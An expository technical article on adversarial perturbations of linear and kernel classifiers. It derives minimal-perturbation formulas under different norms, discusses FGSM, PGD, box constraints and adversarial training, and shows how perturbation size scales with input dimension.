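# Adversarial perturbations of linear and kernel classifiers, and how their size and cost depend on input dimension

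## Linear classifiers, kernel classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a classifier's output. For a spam filter that takes word counts as input, it may be a few altered words. For an image classifier, it may be a faint pattern spread over the pixels. Neural networks are the best-known example, but the effect also occurs in linear and kernel classifiers, which are much simpler and can be studied more exactly. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, with fixed weights, and the sign of the sum determines the class. A kernel classifier instead uses the sign of a weighted sum of the input's similarities to training examples. A short formula gives the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's output, but an attacker usually has to search for the smallest one that changes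 a kernel classifier's output. Both the size of that perturbation and the effort of finding it depend on the input dimension d, the number of coordinates of an input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784.

### Linear scores

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of d weights, w·x is the sum of each weight times its coordinate, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b. The answer is +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 if it is negative; in the malware detectors that Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked, +1 stands for a malicious file. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary. For a linear classifier this is a flat surface, a line if d = 2. The vector w stands at right angles to it, and b shifts it back and forth. (With more than two classes, a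 model computes one score per class and picks the highest, and the gap between two scores then does the work of f.)

Suppose a three-pixel image has values x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) on a scale from 0 to 1, and let w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −0.5. The score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier outputs +1.

### Kernels and training

Many classes cannot be separated by a flat surface. A kernel classifier gets a curved boundary by mapping each input x to a vector of features Φ(x) and applying a linear classifier to those features. Φ is called the feature map, and the kernel K(x, z) equals the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(z). For inputs with two coordinates, the kernel K(x, z) = (x·z)² corresponds to the features x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁ and x₂². For images with d = 784, the same kernel corresponds to 614,656 features, but computing it takes only one inner product of two 784-dimensional vectors and one squaring.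 *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) gives the condition for a function K to be a kernel, which is that the double sum Σ aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative for any finite set of inputs xᵢ and any real numbers aᵢ. Some kernels correspond to infinitely many features, which no program could list.

Hofmann and colleagues begin with a simple classifier that averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average is nearer. This rule is linear in feature space, and its weight vector is the difference of the two averages. The score is the input's mean similarity to the positive training points, minus its mean similarity to the negative ones, plus a constant. The similarities and the constant depend only on kernel values, so the score can be computed without the feature vectors.

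Other methods weight the n training points unequally, and the score takes the general form

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

The representer theorem explains why this form is so common. Suppose training minimises a loss on the training points plus a penalty that grows with the length of the weight vector in feature space. This length is called the RKHS norm, after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that a kernel generates. Every minimiser of the loss plus penalty is a weighted sum of kernel values at the training points, even when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Roughly, any part of the weight vector perpendicular to all the training features would add length without changing any training score, so the penalty removes it. Hofmann and colleagues state the theorem without b. Support vector machines add b but don't penalise it, and the kernel sum keeps its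 form.

The RKHS norm ‖f‖ matters for robustness because it limits how fast the score can change. The difference |f(x) − f(z)| is at most ‖f‖ times the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(z).

Four kernels recur in the literature:

| Kernel | K(x, z) | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−γ‖x − z‖²) | precision γ; a large γ means a narrow kernel |
| Laplace | exp(−‖x − z‖/σ) | length scale σ |
| Polynomial | (x·z + k)^m | degree m; with m = 1 and k = 0 the classifier is linear |
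| Matérn, with ν = 3/2 | (1 + √3‖x − z‖/σ) exp(−√3‖x − z‖/σ) | length scale σ, smoothness ν |

The Matérn kernels are a family that includes the Laplace kernel, at ν = 1/2, and the Gaussian kernel, in the limit of large ν (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*). Yadav and colleagues also write the Gaussian kernel with a length scale σ, which is equivalent to setting γ = 1/(2σ²). They use Euclidean distance in the Laplace kernel, whereas Biggio and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences.

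Three training losses are common. For a true label y of +1 or −1, the support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). Kernel logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). Kernel ridge regression uses the square loss, (y − f(x))², and its coefficients αᵢ solve a single system of n linear equations. The hinge loss is zero once y f(x) reaches 1, so training points with y f(x) > 1 have αᵢ = 0 and drop out of the sum. The remaining points are the support vectors.

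### Perturbations, norms and margins

An attacker replaces x by x + δ. The budget ε is the largest allowed size of the perturbation δ, measured in some norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For the three-pixel image, δ = (−0.3, 0.4, 0) has size 0.5 in ℓ2, 0.4 in ℓ∞ and 0.7 in ℓ1. It changes the image to (0.2, 1.0, 0.2) and the score to −0.7, so the answer flips. Pixels must also stay within their range, here 0 to 1.

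That perturbation is much larger than it needs to be. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ, and the most effective δ depends on which norm limits its size. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and shifts the score by (2 + 1 + 2)ε = 5ε. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the best δ is parallel to w and shifts the score by 3ε. Under an ℓ1 limit of ε, the best δ changes only a pixel with the largest absolute weight and shifts the score by 2ε. The multipliers 5, 3 and 2 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of w. Each is the dual of the norm that limits δ, meaning the largest change in w·x per unit of perturbation. In general, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

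The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that brings the classifier's score to zero, where its answer flips. For a linear classifier, it equals |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w, which in the example is 0.06 in ℓ∞, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 0.15 in ℓ1. No such formula holds for a kernel classifier, because the gradient of its score varies with the input. The score-to-gradient ratio, |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of the gradient at x, equals the boundary distance for linear classifiers and estimates it for other smooth ones. Yadav and colleagues measured boundary distances directly by repeatedly running an attack to narrow down the smallest perturbation budget at which it succeeds. Since an attack can miss a smaller perturbation, this measurement can be too high but not too low.

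The word "margin" causes much of the confusion in this field. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* by Petersen and Zech (2025) uses "decision margin" for an input's distance to the boundary. Elsewhere the word can mean the score, usually multiplied by the true label, as in the hinge loss with its threshold of 1. Scores have no fixed scale. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score of the three-pixel image from 0.3 to 3 but doesn't change the boundary or any distance to it. A large score is therefore not evidence of robustness until it is divided by the size of the gradient.

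The training margin is the smallest distance from the boundary to any correctly classified training point. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the basic linear support vector machine as the method that maximizes this distance. The margin depends only on the training set, so a new input can lie much closer to the boundary than any training point.

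A kernel support vector machine enlarges the margin in feature space, where distances differ from those in pixel space. For the Gaussian kernel, the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(z) is √(2 − 2K(x, z)), which stays below √2 however far apart the two inputs are. Moving an input by 0.5 moves its feature vector by 0.67 when γ = 1 and by 1.35 when γ = 10. The same feature-space margin can therefore protect against input perturbations of very different sizes. Unless stated otherwise, "training margin" refers to the margin in input space.

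### What counts as an adversarial example

A perturbation that changes a classifier's answer does not always cause a mistake, because a large enough perturbation also changes the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of an adversarial input in use. Here h(x) is the classifier's answer for an input x, c(x) is the true label, and x′ is the perturbed input. Under the prediction-change definition, x′ is adversarial if h(x′) ≠ h(x), regardless of the true label. The error-region definition requires h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier must be wrong about the perturbed input. The corrupted-instance definition requires h(x′) ≠ c(x), because it treats x′ as a damaged copy of x whose original label the classifier should recover.

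The definitions coincide if the classifier is right about x and the perturbation is too small to alter the true label, since h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then all the same. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that for accurate classifiers and small perturbations both conditions nearly hold, and few experimenters worry about the difference. Yadav and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation by prediction change but robust accuracy by the original true label. (Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every perturbation within the budget. An attack can only give an upper estimate of it.)

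In theoretical work, the choice of definition can decide the result. A classifier identical to the truth has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but it may have many under the other two, because small changes to inputs near the true boundary can change their class. Diochnos and colleagues worked out a less extreme case with strings of random bits and rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Such a rule is a linear classifier because it adds up the listed bits and checks whether the total equals the length of the list. Suppose the learned list has 100 bits and the true list has 10. If an adversarial example must change the classifier's answer, an attacker has to alter about 50 bits on average, because about half of the 100 are 0 and all of these must become 1. Under the error-region definition, the attacker only has to make the classifier wrong,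 and at most 11 changes are enough, because setting the ten bits of the true list to 1 makes "yes" the correct answer while the classifier normally still answers "no".

Petersen and Zech avoid the problem with a stricter definition. The inputs x and x′ must have the same true class, and the classifier must classify x correctly and x′ incorrectly. Any such example satisfies all three definitions above. They also allow the true label to take a third value for inputs that belong to neither class, such as an image of pure noise.

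### What the attacker can see

All these definitions concern whether a suitable x′ exists. Finding it is a separate matter, and depends on access.

A white-box attacker knows the trained model, which means w and b for a linear classifier, or the kernel, the coefficients and the training points for a kernel classifier. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the score and follow it. An attacker with score-only access can submit inputs and read their scores, but has to estimate the gradient. One method is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Yadav and colleagues used. It draws a random vector Δ of +1s and −1s and evaluates the loss at x + tΔ and x − tΔ for a small step t. The difference of the two values, divided by 2t and multiplied by Δ, is a noisy estimate of the whole gradient. Each estimate takes two queries whatever the dimension, but a single estimate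 may be too noisy to use, and averaging over more draws requires two queries for each.

An attacker with label-only access learns only the sign, but that can be enough to attack a simple model. Diochnos and colleagues point out that, for the bit-list rules above, an attacker can start from the string of all 1s, switch off one bit at a time and work out the complete list from the d answers. An attacker may also collect similar data, train a substitute classifier and attack that. Biggio and colleagues studied this case and recommended labelling the data with the target's answers where the attacker can get them.

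### A short history

Spammers were attacking learned filters before researchers wrote about such attacks. When a filter learned that "cheap" signals spam, spammers wrote "che4p", and the filter's owners retrained it on the new messages. Biggio and colleagues, in a 2014 chapter, call this a reactive arms race. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest between a spam filter and its opponent as a formal game. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek asked how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter, by querying it, to evade it with only small changes to a message.

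For some years after that, researchers studying evasion kept to linear classifiers and others with similarly convenient geometry. Biggio and colleagues (first published in 2013, online in its present form since 2017) went further by using gradient descent on the classifier's score. Their method applies to any classifier with a differentiable score, including support vector machines with curved boundaries and neural networks. They tested it on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files.

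Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues produced pairs of images that look the same to a person but that a neural network labels differently. Diochnos and colleagues suggest that this close visual resemblance prompted the surge of research that followed. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in a space with many coordinates is enough to cause such errors, because many tiny changes, each in the right direction, add up to a large change in the score. Until then, the strong nonlinearity of deep networks had seemed the obvious cause. Their argument made linear classifiers relevant again as a possible explanation for what happens in much larger models. Kernel classifiers became relevant again after theorists showed that very wide networks behave almost like kernel classifiers when their weights stay close to their random starting values during training, which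 is now called the lazy regime.

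## The smallest perturbation that flips a linear classifier

The formula for a linear classifier's boundary distance, |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w, follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits how large an inner product can be. Write ‖δ‖ for the norm that limits the perturbation and ‖w‖∗ for its dual. Then

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖∗ ‖δ‖.

To flip the answer, the change in the score, w·δ, must have the opposite sign to f(x) and be at least as large in magnitude, so |w·δ| ≥ |f(x)|. Since |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖∗‖δ‖, the perturbation must satisfy ‖δ‖ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖∗.

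A perturbation of exactly this size exists, because for every w there is a direction that makes Hölder's inequality an equality. If an ℓp norm limits δ and ℓq is its dual, this direction has coordinates sign(wᵢ)|wᵢ|^(q−1), divided by a constant that makes its ℓp norm 1 (*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives the constant). The attacker moves the input against this direction if the score is positive and along it if the score is negative. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the resulting formula for the nearest boundary point to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis and notes that it holds for every p ≥ 1.

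For ℓ2, the exponent q − 1 is 1, which gives w. For ℓ∞, it is 0, which leaves only the signs of the weights. For ℓ1, it is infinite, so the largest weight dominates all the others.

For example, suppose a linear classifier gives a greyscale image with d = 784 a score of 2, and each of its weights is +0.1 or −0.1. The weight vector w then has an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, an ℓ1 norm of 78.4 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1.

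| Norm limiting δ | Smallest δ that brings the score to zero | Distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂² | 2/2.8 ≈ 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | −f(x) sign(w) / ‖w‖₁ | 2/78.4 ≈ 0.026 |
| ℓ1 | −f(x)/wₖ in the coordinate k with the largest absolute weight, 0 elsewhere | 2/0.1 = 20 |

A change of 0.026 is between six and seven of the 255 steps from black to white in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks produce the same perturbation here because all the weights have the same size, but they differ when the sizes are unequal. For the three-pixel image with w = (2, −1, 2) and a score of 0.3, the best ℓ2 perturbation is about (−0.067, 0.033, −0.067) and the best ℓ∞ perturbation is (−0.06, 0.06, −0.06).

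These perturbations end exactly on the boundary, where the score is zero, so in practice an attacker goes slightly further. Petersen and Zech double the ℓ∞ perturbation in their example, which turns a score of 2 into −2. A much smaller excess is usually enough. In *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* (2022), Su and Li computed perturbations numerically and required the score to pass zero by a set tolerance. They used 366 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 (d = 784). Their attack on a linear support vector machine flipped the classification of every image once the tolerance exceeded 10⁻⁵.

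### Pixels with a limited range

A pixel whose values run from 0 to 1 can't change by 20, but the attacker in the example can still flip the classifier at an ℓ1 distance of 20 by spreading the change across pixels, because all the weights are equally large. Moving twenty pixels across their full range shifts the score by 20 × 0.1 = 2. If the weights differ, the attacker moves the pixel with the largest absolute weight to the end of its range, then the next largest, and stops when the score reaches zero. Each further pixel shifts the score less per unit of change, so the distance can exceed |f(x)| / ‖w‖∞.

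Limits of this kind are called box constraints, because the allowed images fill a d-dimensional box. They matter for the other norms too, since a black pixel can't become darker. Suppose that every pixel in the example is either black (0) or white (1), and that half of them can't move in the direction the attacker needs. The other 392 pixels shift the score by 39.2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, so the ℓ∞ distance doubles to about 0.051. The ℓ2 distance rises from 0.71 to 1.01, while the ℓ1 distance stays at 20, because changing twenty of the movable pixels is enough.

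In an image with many shades of grey, pixels run out of room at different budgets. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, the largest possible shift of the score is

Σ |wᵢ| min(ε, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the room left in pixel i: xᵢ if the attacker darkens it and 1 − xᵢ if the attacker brightens it. The sum never falls as ε grows, so the attacker can find the distance by bisection. In the black-and-white image, a budget of 0.5 is enough to flip the answer, and so are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. A budget of 0.031 is too small, because it shifts the score by only 1.2. The next trial is halfway between 0.031 and 0.0625, and after ten trials the attacker knows the distance to within 0.001.

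Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, showed how to compute the exact distance without bisection. For ℓ∞, their method sorts the pixels by how far each can move before reaching the end of its range. Between neighbouring values in the sorted list, the change in score grows linearly with the budget, so a single division gives the distance. They also used sorting for ℓ2 and ℓ1. In the ℓ2 case, the attacker lengthens the perturbation along w, stopping each pixel at the end of its range, until the score reaches zero.

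Many attacks compute the perturbation without box constraints, then clip each pixel to its range. DeepFool, which treats a neural network as locally linear, works this way. If the aim is the smallest perturbation, clipping can leave the score short of zero, because the clipped pixels change the score less than planned. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, built an attack that instead solves the box-constrained problem exactly.

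If the budget is fixed, clipping is harmless for ℓ∞. The budget limits each pixel to an interval around its original value, the pixel range limits it to another, and the attacker moves the pixel to an end of their overlap. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that for ℓ2, projecting onto the budget and then clipping to the pixel range does not generally give the nearest allowed image. It also reports that earlier researchers found this shortcut weakens ℓ1 attacks.

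Box constraints can also make an attack impossible. The valid image with the lowest score has a 0 wherever the weight is positive and a 1 wherever it is negative. If this image has a positive score, the classifier assigns every valid image to the same class, and no perturbation budget is large enough to change that. This shouldn't happen for a useful two-class classifier, but it can happen at a step of Croce and Hein's attack, which replaces a curved boundary with a flat one. In that case, the attack uses the corner of the box nearest to the flat boundary.

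### Why one gradient step is enough

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a quick approximate attack on neural networks, and noted that it is exact for logistic regression. If a linear classifier's loss falls as y f(x) rises, the gradient of the loss with respect to x is a negative multiple of y w. FGSM therefore adds −ε y sign(w), which is the best perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε for a correctly classified input.

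The choice of loss matters only if the gradient vanishes. If the score is 2 and the true label is +1, the hinge loss and its gradient are both zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The logistic loss still has a nonzero gradient there, and an attacker can always use the gradient of the score itself.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the nearest allowed perturbation after each one. Repeating steps gains nothing against a linear score, because the gradient points the same way everywhere and a first step of size ε in every coordinate already reaches the best corner of the allowed cube. A second step leaves the cube, and the projection returns the perturbation to the same corner. With smaller steps or a random start, PGD reaches that corner later. More steps can help only when an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget is combined with box constraints, since a pixel at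 the end of its range leaves part of the budget for others.

The same perturbation can also work for a whole class, because the change in the score, w·δ, doesn't depend on x. In the 784-weight example, moving every pixel by 0.05 against the sign of its weight lowers every score by 3.92. This flips all positive inputs with scores below 3.92, as long as their pixels can change by that much and stay within the allowed range. The reverse perturbation flips negative inputs in the same way. No single perturbation can flip inputs of both classes, since it either raises all the scores or lowers them all. *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) derives explicit formulas for perturbations made for one input, for a class and for a whole dataset, when the classifier is a linear support vector machine with two classes.

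Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model they trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model's error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. People cannot recognise any connection between the perturbation's pattern of signs and the difference between a 3 and a 7. This ε is large, about ten times the ℓ∞ distance in the 784-weight example. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or background, so people can still read the digits easily.

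FGSM is exact for this model, so 99% is the true worst-case error at that budget if pixel values may go outside the range 0 to 1. Clipping them to that range would weaken the attack, though in the black-and-white example above it only doubled the required budget, to 0.051. The error rate at a single budget doesn't show the smallest perturbation that flips each image's classification, which may be far below 0.25 for many of the images.

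### Several classes

With more than two classes, each class j has its own linear score fⱼ(x) = wⱼ·x + bⱼ. Let c be the class with the highest score. Class j overtakes c where f_c − fⱼ falls to zero. This difference is itself a linear score, with weight vector w_c − wⱼ, so the distance to that boundary is

(f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖w_c − wⱼ‖∗.

The boundary distance of x is the smallest of these values over all classes other than c. Hein and Andriushchenko obtained it as a special case of a lower bound for smooth classifiers. The bound is exact when the scores are linear.

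The nearest class need not have the second-highest score. Suppose a digit classifier gives an image scores of 5 for "3", 4 for "8" and 3 for "7". If the ℓ1 norm of the weight difference is 20 between "3" and "8" and 80 between "3" and "7", the ℓ∞ distance is 1/20 = 0.05 to the boundary with "8" and 2/80 = 0.025 to the boundary with "7", so "7" is nearer. An attacker therefore has to compute the distance for every pair that includes c, and two images of the same class may need different perturbations.

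With more than two classes, FGSM is not always optimal. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. For a correctly classified input, the gradient of this loss is the sum of the differences wⱼ − w_c, each weighted by the probability of class j. FGSM follows the signs of this sum, which may differ from the signs of the difference for the nearest class. At a large budget, this mismatch may hardly matter. On all ten MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 against a linear classifier of this type and raised its error rate to 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

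### The worst-case loss and training

The same argument gives the greatest damage that an attacker can do within a fixed budget. For two classes and a true label y of +1 or −1, the lowest value that y f(x + δ) can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is

y f(x) − ε‖w‖∗.

Any loss that falls as y f(x) rises is largest at this value. Attacking a linear classifier thus amounts to subtracting ε‖w‖∗ from the score in the loss. In the 784-weight example, with y = +1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the score drops from 2 to 1.216 and the logistic loss rises from 0.13 to 0.26. With a budget of 0.05, the score drops to −1.92 and the loss reaches 2.06. (In Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, the printed formula multiplies the norm by y as well. For inputs with y = −1, this would make the attack reduce the loss.)

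We can therefore compute a linear classifier's robust accuracy without running an attack. Ignoring box constraints, it is the share of test inputs with y f(x) > ε‖w‖∗. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, state that when b = 0, a perturbation within the budget can flip the prediction exactly when ε‖w‖∗ ≥ |w·x|. They also study the stricter case in which the perturbation must leave the true score unchanged.

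Adversarial training means fitting a model to perturbed training inputs. A neural network usually needs a new round of attacks as its weights change, but for a linear classifier one can minimise the sum of the worst-case losses directly. If the original loss is convex, as the hinge and logistic losses are, the new problem is convex too, so it has no poor local minima. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) uses an extra variable to move the norm into a constraint, and derives the projection onto the constraint set for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

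The term ε‖w‖∗ resembles weight decay, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that weight decay adds its penalty outside the loss, where its strength is constant, whereas adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖∗ from the score inside the loss. The effect of adversarial training therefore fades for training points that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin. With the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, a small increase in ‖w‖₁ raises the loss by 0.0023 per unit if the score is held at 2, and by about 0.000001 per unit if the score is held at 10, starting from the same weights. An ℓ1 weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01 would add 0.01 per unit in both cases.

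This difference changes the solution that training reaches. If some linear classifier puts every training point on the correct side of the boundary at a distance greater than ε, all its worst-case scores are positive, and scaling up w and b pushes the logistic loss towards zero. Adversarial training then puts no limit on the size of the weights, while weight decay still does. If no such classifier exists, larger weights eventually increase the loss on some points, so adversarial training limits their size. It can then worsen underfitting, as Goodfellow and colleagues warned.

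They also argued that ℓ1 weight decay is too pessimistic when there are several classes, because it treats each class's score as if an attacker could perturb it separately. A single δ usually can't line up with all the weight vectors at once.

Whichever method a trainer uses, the norm has to match the attack. The 784 weights of ±0.1 have an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, and so does a weight vector with a single weight of 2.8 and zeros elsewhere. An ordinary support vector machine penalises the ℓ2 norm, so its penalty is the same for both. At a score of 2, both have an ℓ2 distance of 0.71, but the single weight raises the ℓ∞ distance from 0.026 to 0.71 and cuts the ℓ1 distance from 20 to 0.71. Vilucchio and colleagues recommend penalising the dual norm of the expected attack, which for ℓ∞ attacks is the ℓ1 norm. In practice, trainers have to balance this penalty against accuracy, since one pixel is rarely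 enough to tell two classes apart.

Whatever penalty is used in training, a linear score changes at the same rate everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that it therefore can't be flat around the training points and steep between the classes.

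## How the required perturbation changes with dimension

Digital images usually store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues started their explanation of adversarial examples from this limit. If the classes are well separated, a classifier should not change its output when each pixel changes by less than the image file can record. A linear classifier may still do so, because the small changes add up across pixels. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, which limits the change in each pixel to ε, an attacker can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁. This equals εmd, where m is the average absolute weight and d is the input dimension. With ε and m fixed, the shift grows in proportion to d.

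In the 784-weight example, where each weight is +0.1 or −0.1, one step of 1/255 in every pixel can shift the score by 0.31. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528. With weights of the same size, the same step in every value can shift the score by 59. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this effect to accidental steganography, where steganography means hiding one message inside another. The classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if the image contains much stronger patterns.

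This argument considers how the shift grows with d, but not the size of the score w·x, which the shift must exceed to change the classification. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score also grows in proportion to d if weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so the ratio of shift to score stays constant. Their objection holds for some classifiers but not others, depending on how well the weights match the input.

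### When the score keeps pace

Suppose the coordinates of x have a typical size of 1 and average zero over the dataset, b = 0, and the weights also have a typical size of 1. (Rescaling the weights doesn't change any distances.) Then ‖x‖₂ and ‖w‖₂ are both about √d, and ‖w‖₁ is about d. That leaves the score, Σ wᵢxᵢ, to work out.

If the weights have random signs unrelated to the input, the terms wᵢxᵢ are positive as often as negative and largely cancel. Because the d terms are unrelated to each other, their variances add up to about d, so the score has a typical size of √d. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1 in any dimension. The input has length √d, so the perturbation is only 1/√d of the input's length. The ℓ∞ distance is √d/d = 1/√d.

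If training has aligned the weights with the classes, the product y wᵢxᵢ is positive on average in every coordinate for an input with label y. The terms then reinforce each other, and the score is proportional to d. The ℓ2 distance grows as d/√d = √d, as fast as the length of the input, and the ℓ∞ distance stays constant.

A classifier may also give nonzero weight to only k of the d coordinates. Then ‖w‖₂ is about √k and ‖w‖₁ about k. Aligned weights give a score of about k, an ℓ2 distance of √k and a constant ℓ∞ distance. Random weights give a score of about √k, an ℓ2 distance of 1 and an ℓ∞ distance of 1/√k. In both cases, adding coordinates that the classifier ignores does not change the size of the smallest perturbation.

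| Weights | Score | ℓ2 distance | ℓ2 distance relative to ‖x‖₂ | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the input | √d | 1 | 1/√d | 1/√d |
| Aligned with the class in every coordinate | d | √d | constant | constant |
| On k coordinates, aligned | k | √k | √(k/d) | constant |
| On k coordinates, independent of the input | √k | 1 | 1/√d | 1/√k |

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument fits the first row, and Tanay and Griffin's objection fits the second. A trained classifier can also fall between them. Suppose every coordinate is +1 or −1, every weight is 1, and y xᵢ has a small average μ, so that each coordinate is weakly correlated with the class. If the coordinates vary independently within each class, y f(x) has an average of μd and a standard deviation of about √d. With μ = 3/√d, the average is three standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is right about 99.9% of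 the time. The average ℓ∞ distance is μd/d = μ, which is 0.107 for d = 784 and 0.0107 for d = 78,400. The larger classifier is just as accurate, but a perturbation a tenth the size is typically enough to change its output.

Increasing the dimension reduces the ℓ∞ distance here because a classifier with more coordinates can reach the same accuracy when each coordinate is less informative. If the added coordinates are as informative as the old ones, μ stays at 0.107, the classifier becomes more accurate, and its ℓ∞ distance doesn't fall.

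### Enlarging an image

The simplest way to add coordinates to an image is to copy each pixel into a block of b by b identical pixels. This multiplies d by b² and adds no information. If each copy of pixel i gets weight wᵢ/b², the enlarged image has the same score as the original, because each block contributes b² × (wᵢ/b²) × xᵢ = wᵢxᵢ.

The absolute weights in each block add up to |wᵢ|, so ‖w‖₁ does not change and neither does the ℓ∞ distance. The squared weights in a block add up to b² × wᵢ²/b⁴ = wᵢ²/b², so ‖w‖₂ falls by a factor of b and the ℓ2 distance grows by the same factor. The image's ℓ2 norm also grows by a factor of b, since each squared pixel value now appears b² times, so the ratio of the ℓ2 distance to the image's norm is unchanged.

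For the 784-weight example, b = 2 gives d = 3,136 and weights of ±0.025. The ℓ∞ distance stays at 0.026, and the ℓ2 distance doubles from 0.71 to 1.43. Pixel limits do not affect the comparison, because each copy can change by as much as the original pixel. Increasing the resolution alone therefore does not make a linear classifier more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The perturbation needed to get 99% of the test digits misclassified had an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is close to the length of 33 expected if the perturbation grows in proportion to image width.

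This result depends on the even spread of the weights. On enlarged images, only the sum of the weights in a block affects the score, so a classifier could give the four copies of a pixel weights of 0.125, 0.125, −0.075 and −0.075 instead of 0.025 each. The sum is still 0.1, and every enlarged image keeps its score. But the absolute weights in the block now add up to 0.4, and if every block is weighted this way, the ℓ∞ distance falls from 0.026 to 0.0064. The attacker gains by changing the pixels within a block in opposite directions, a pattern that never occurs in the enlarged images.

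A linear support vector machine does not learn such weights. By the representer theorem, its weight vector is a linear combination of the training images. The images are constant within each block, so the weight vector is too.

### Random starting weights

A neural network starts training with random weights, which are not constant within blocks. For these weights, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction that ‖w‖₁ grows in proportion to d. Programmers usually draw a neuron's starting weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. For a single neuron connected to d pixels, the typical weight then has size 1/√d. The average absolute weight m shrinks as the image grows,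 and ‖w‖₁ grows as d × 1/√d = √d. The neuron's output keeps a constant typical size, so its ℓ∞ distance falls as 1/√d, as in the first row of the table.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a similar result for fully connected and convolutional networks with rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When the weights are first set at random, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input grows as √d. Within this class, the rate doesn't depend on the number or arrangement of the layers, because the variance of the initial weights exactly offsets the number of paths from an input pixel to the output. The proof doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers.

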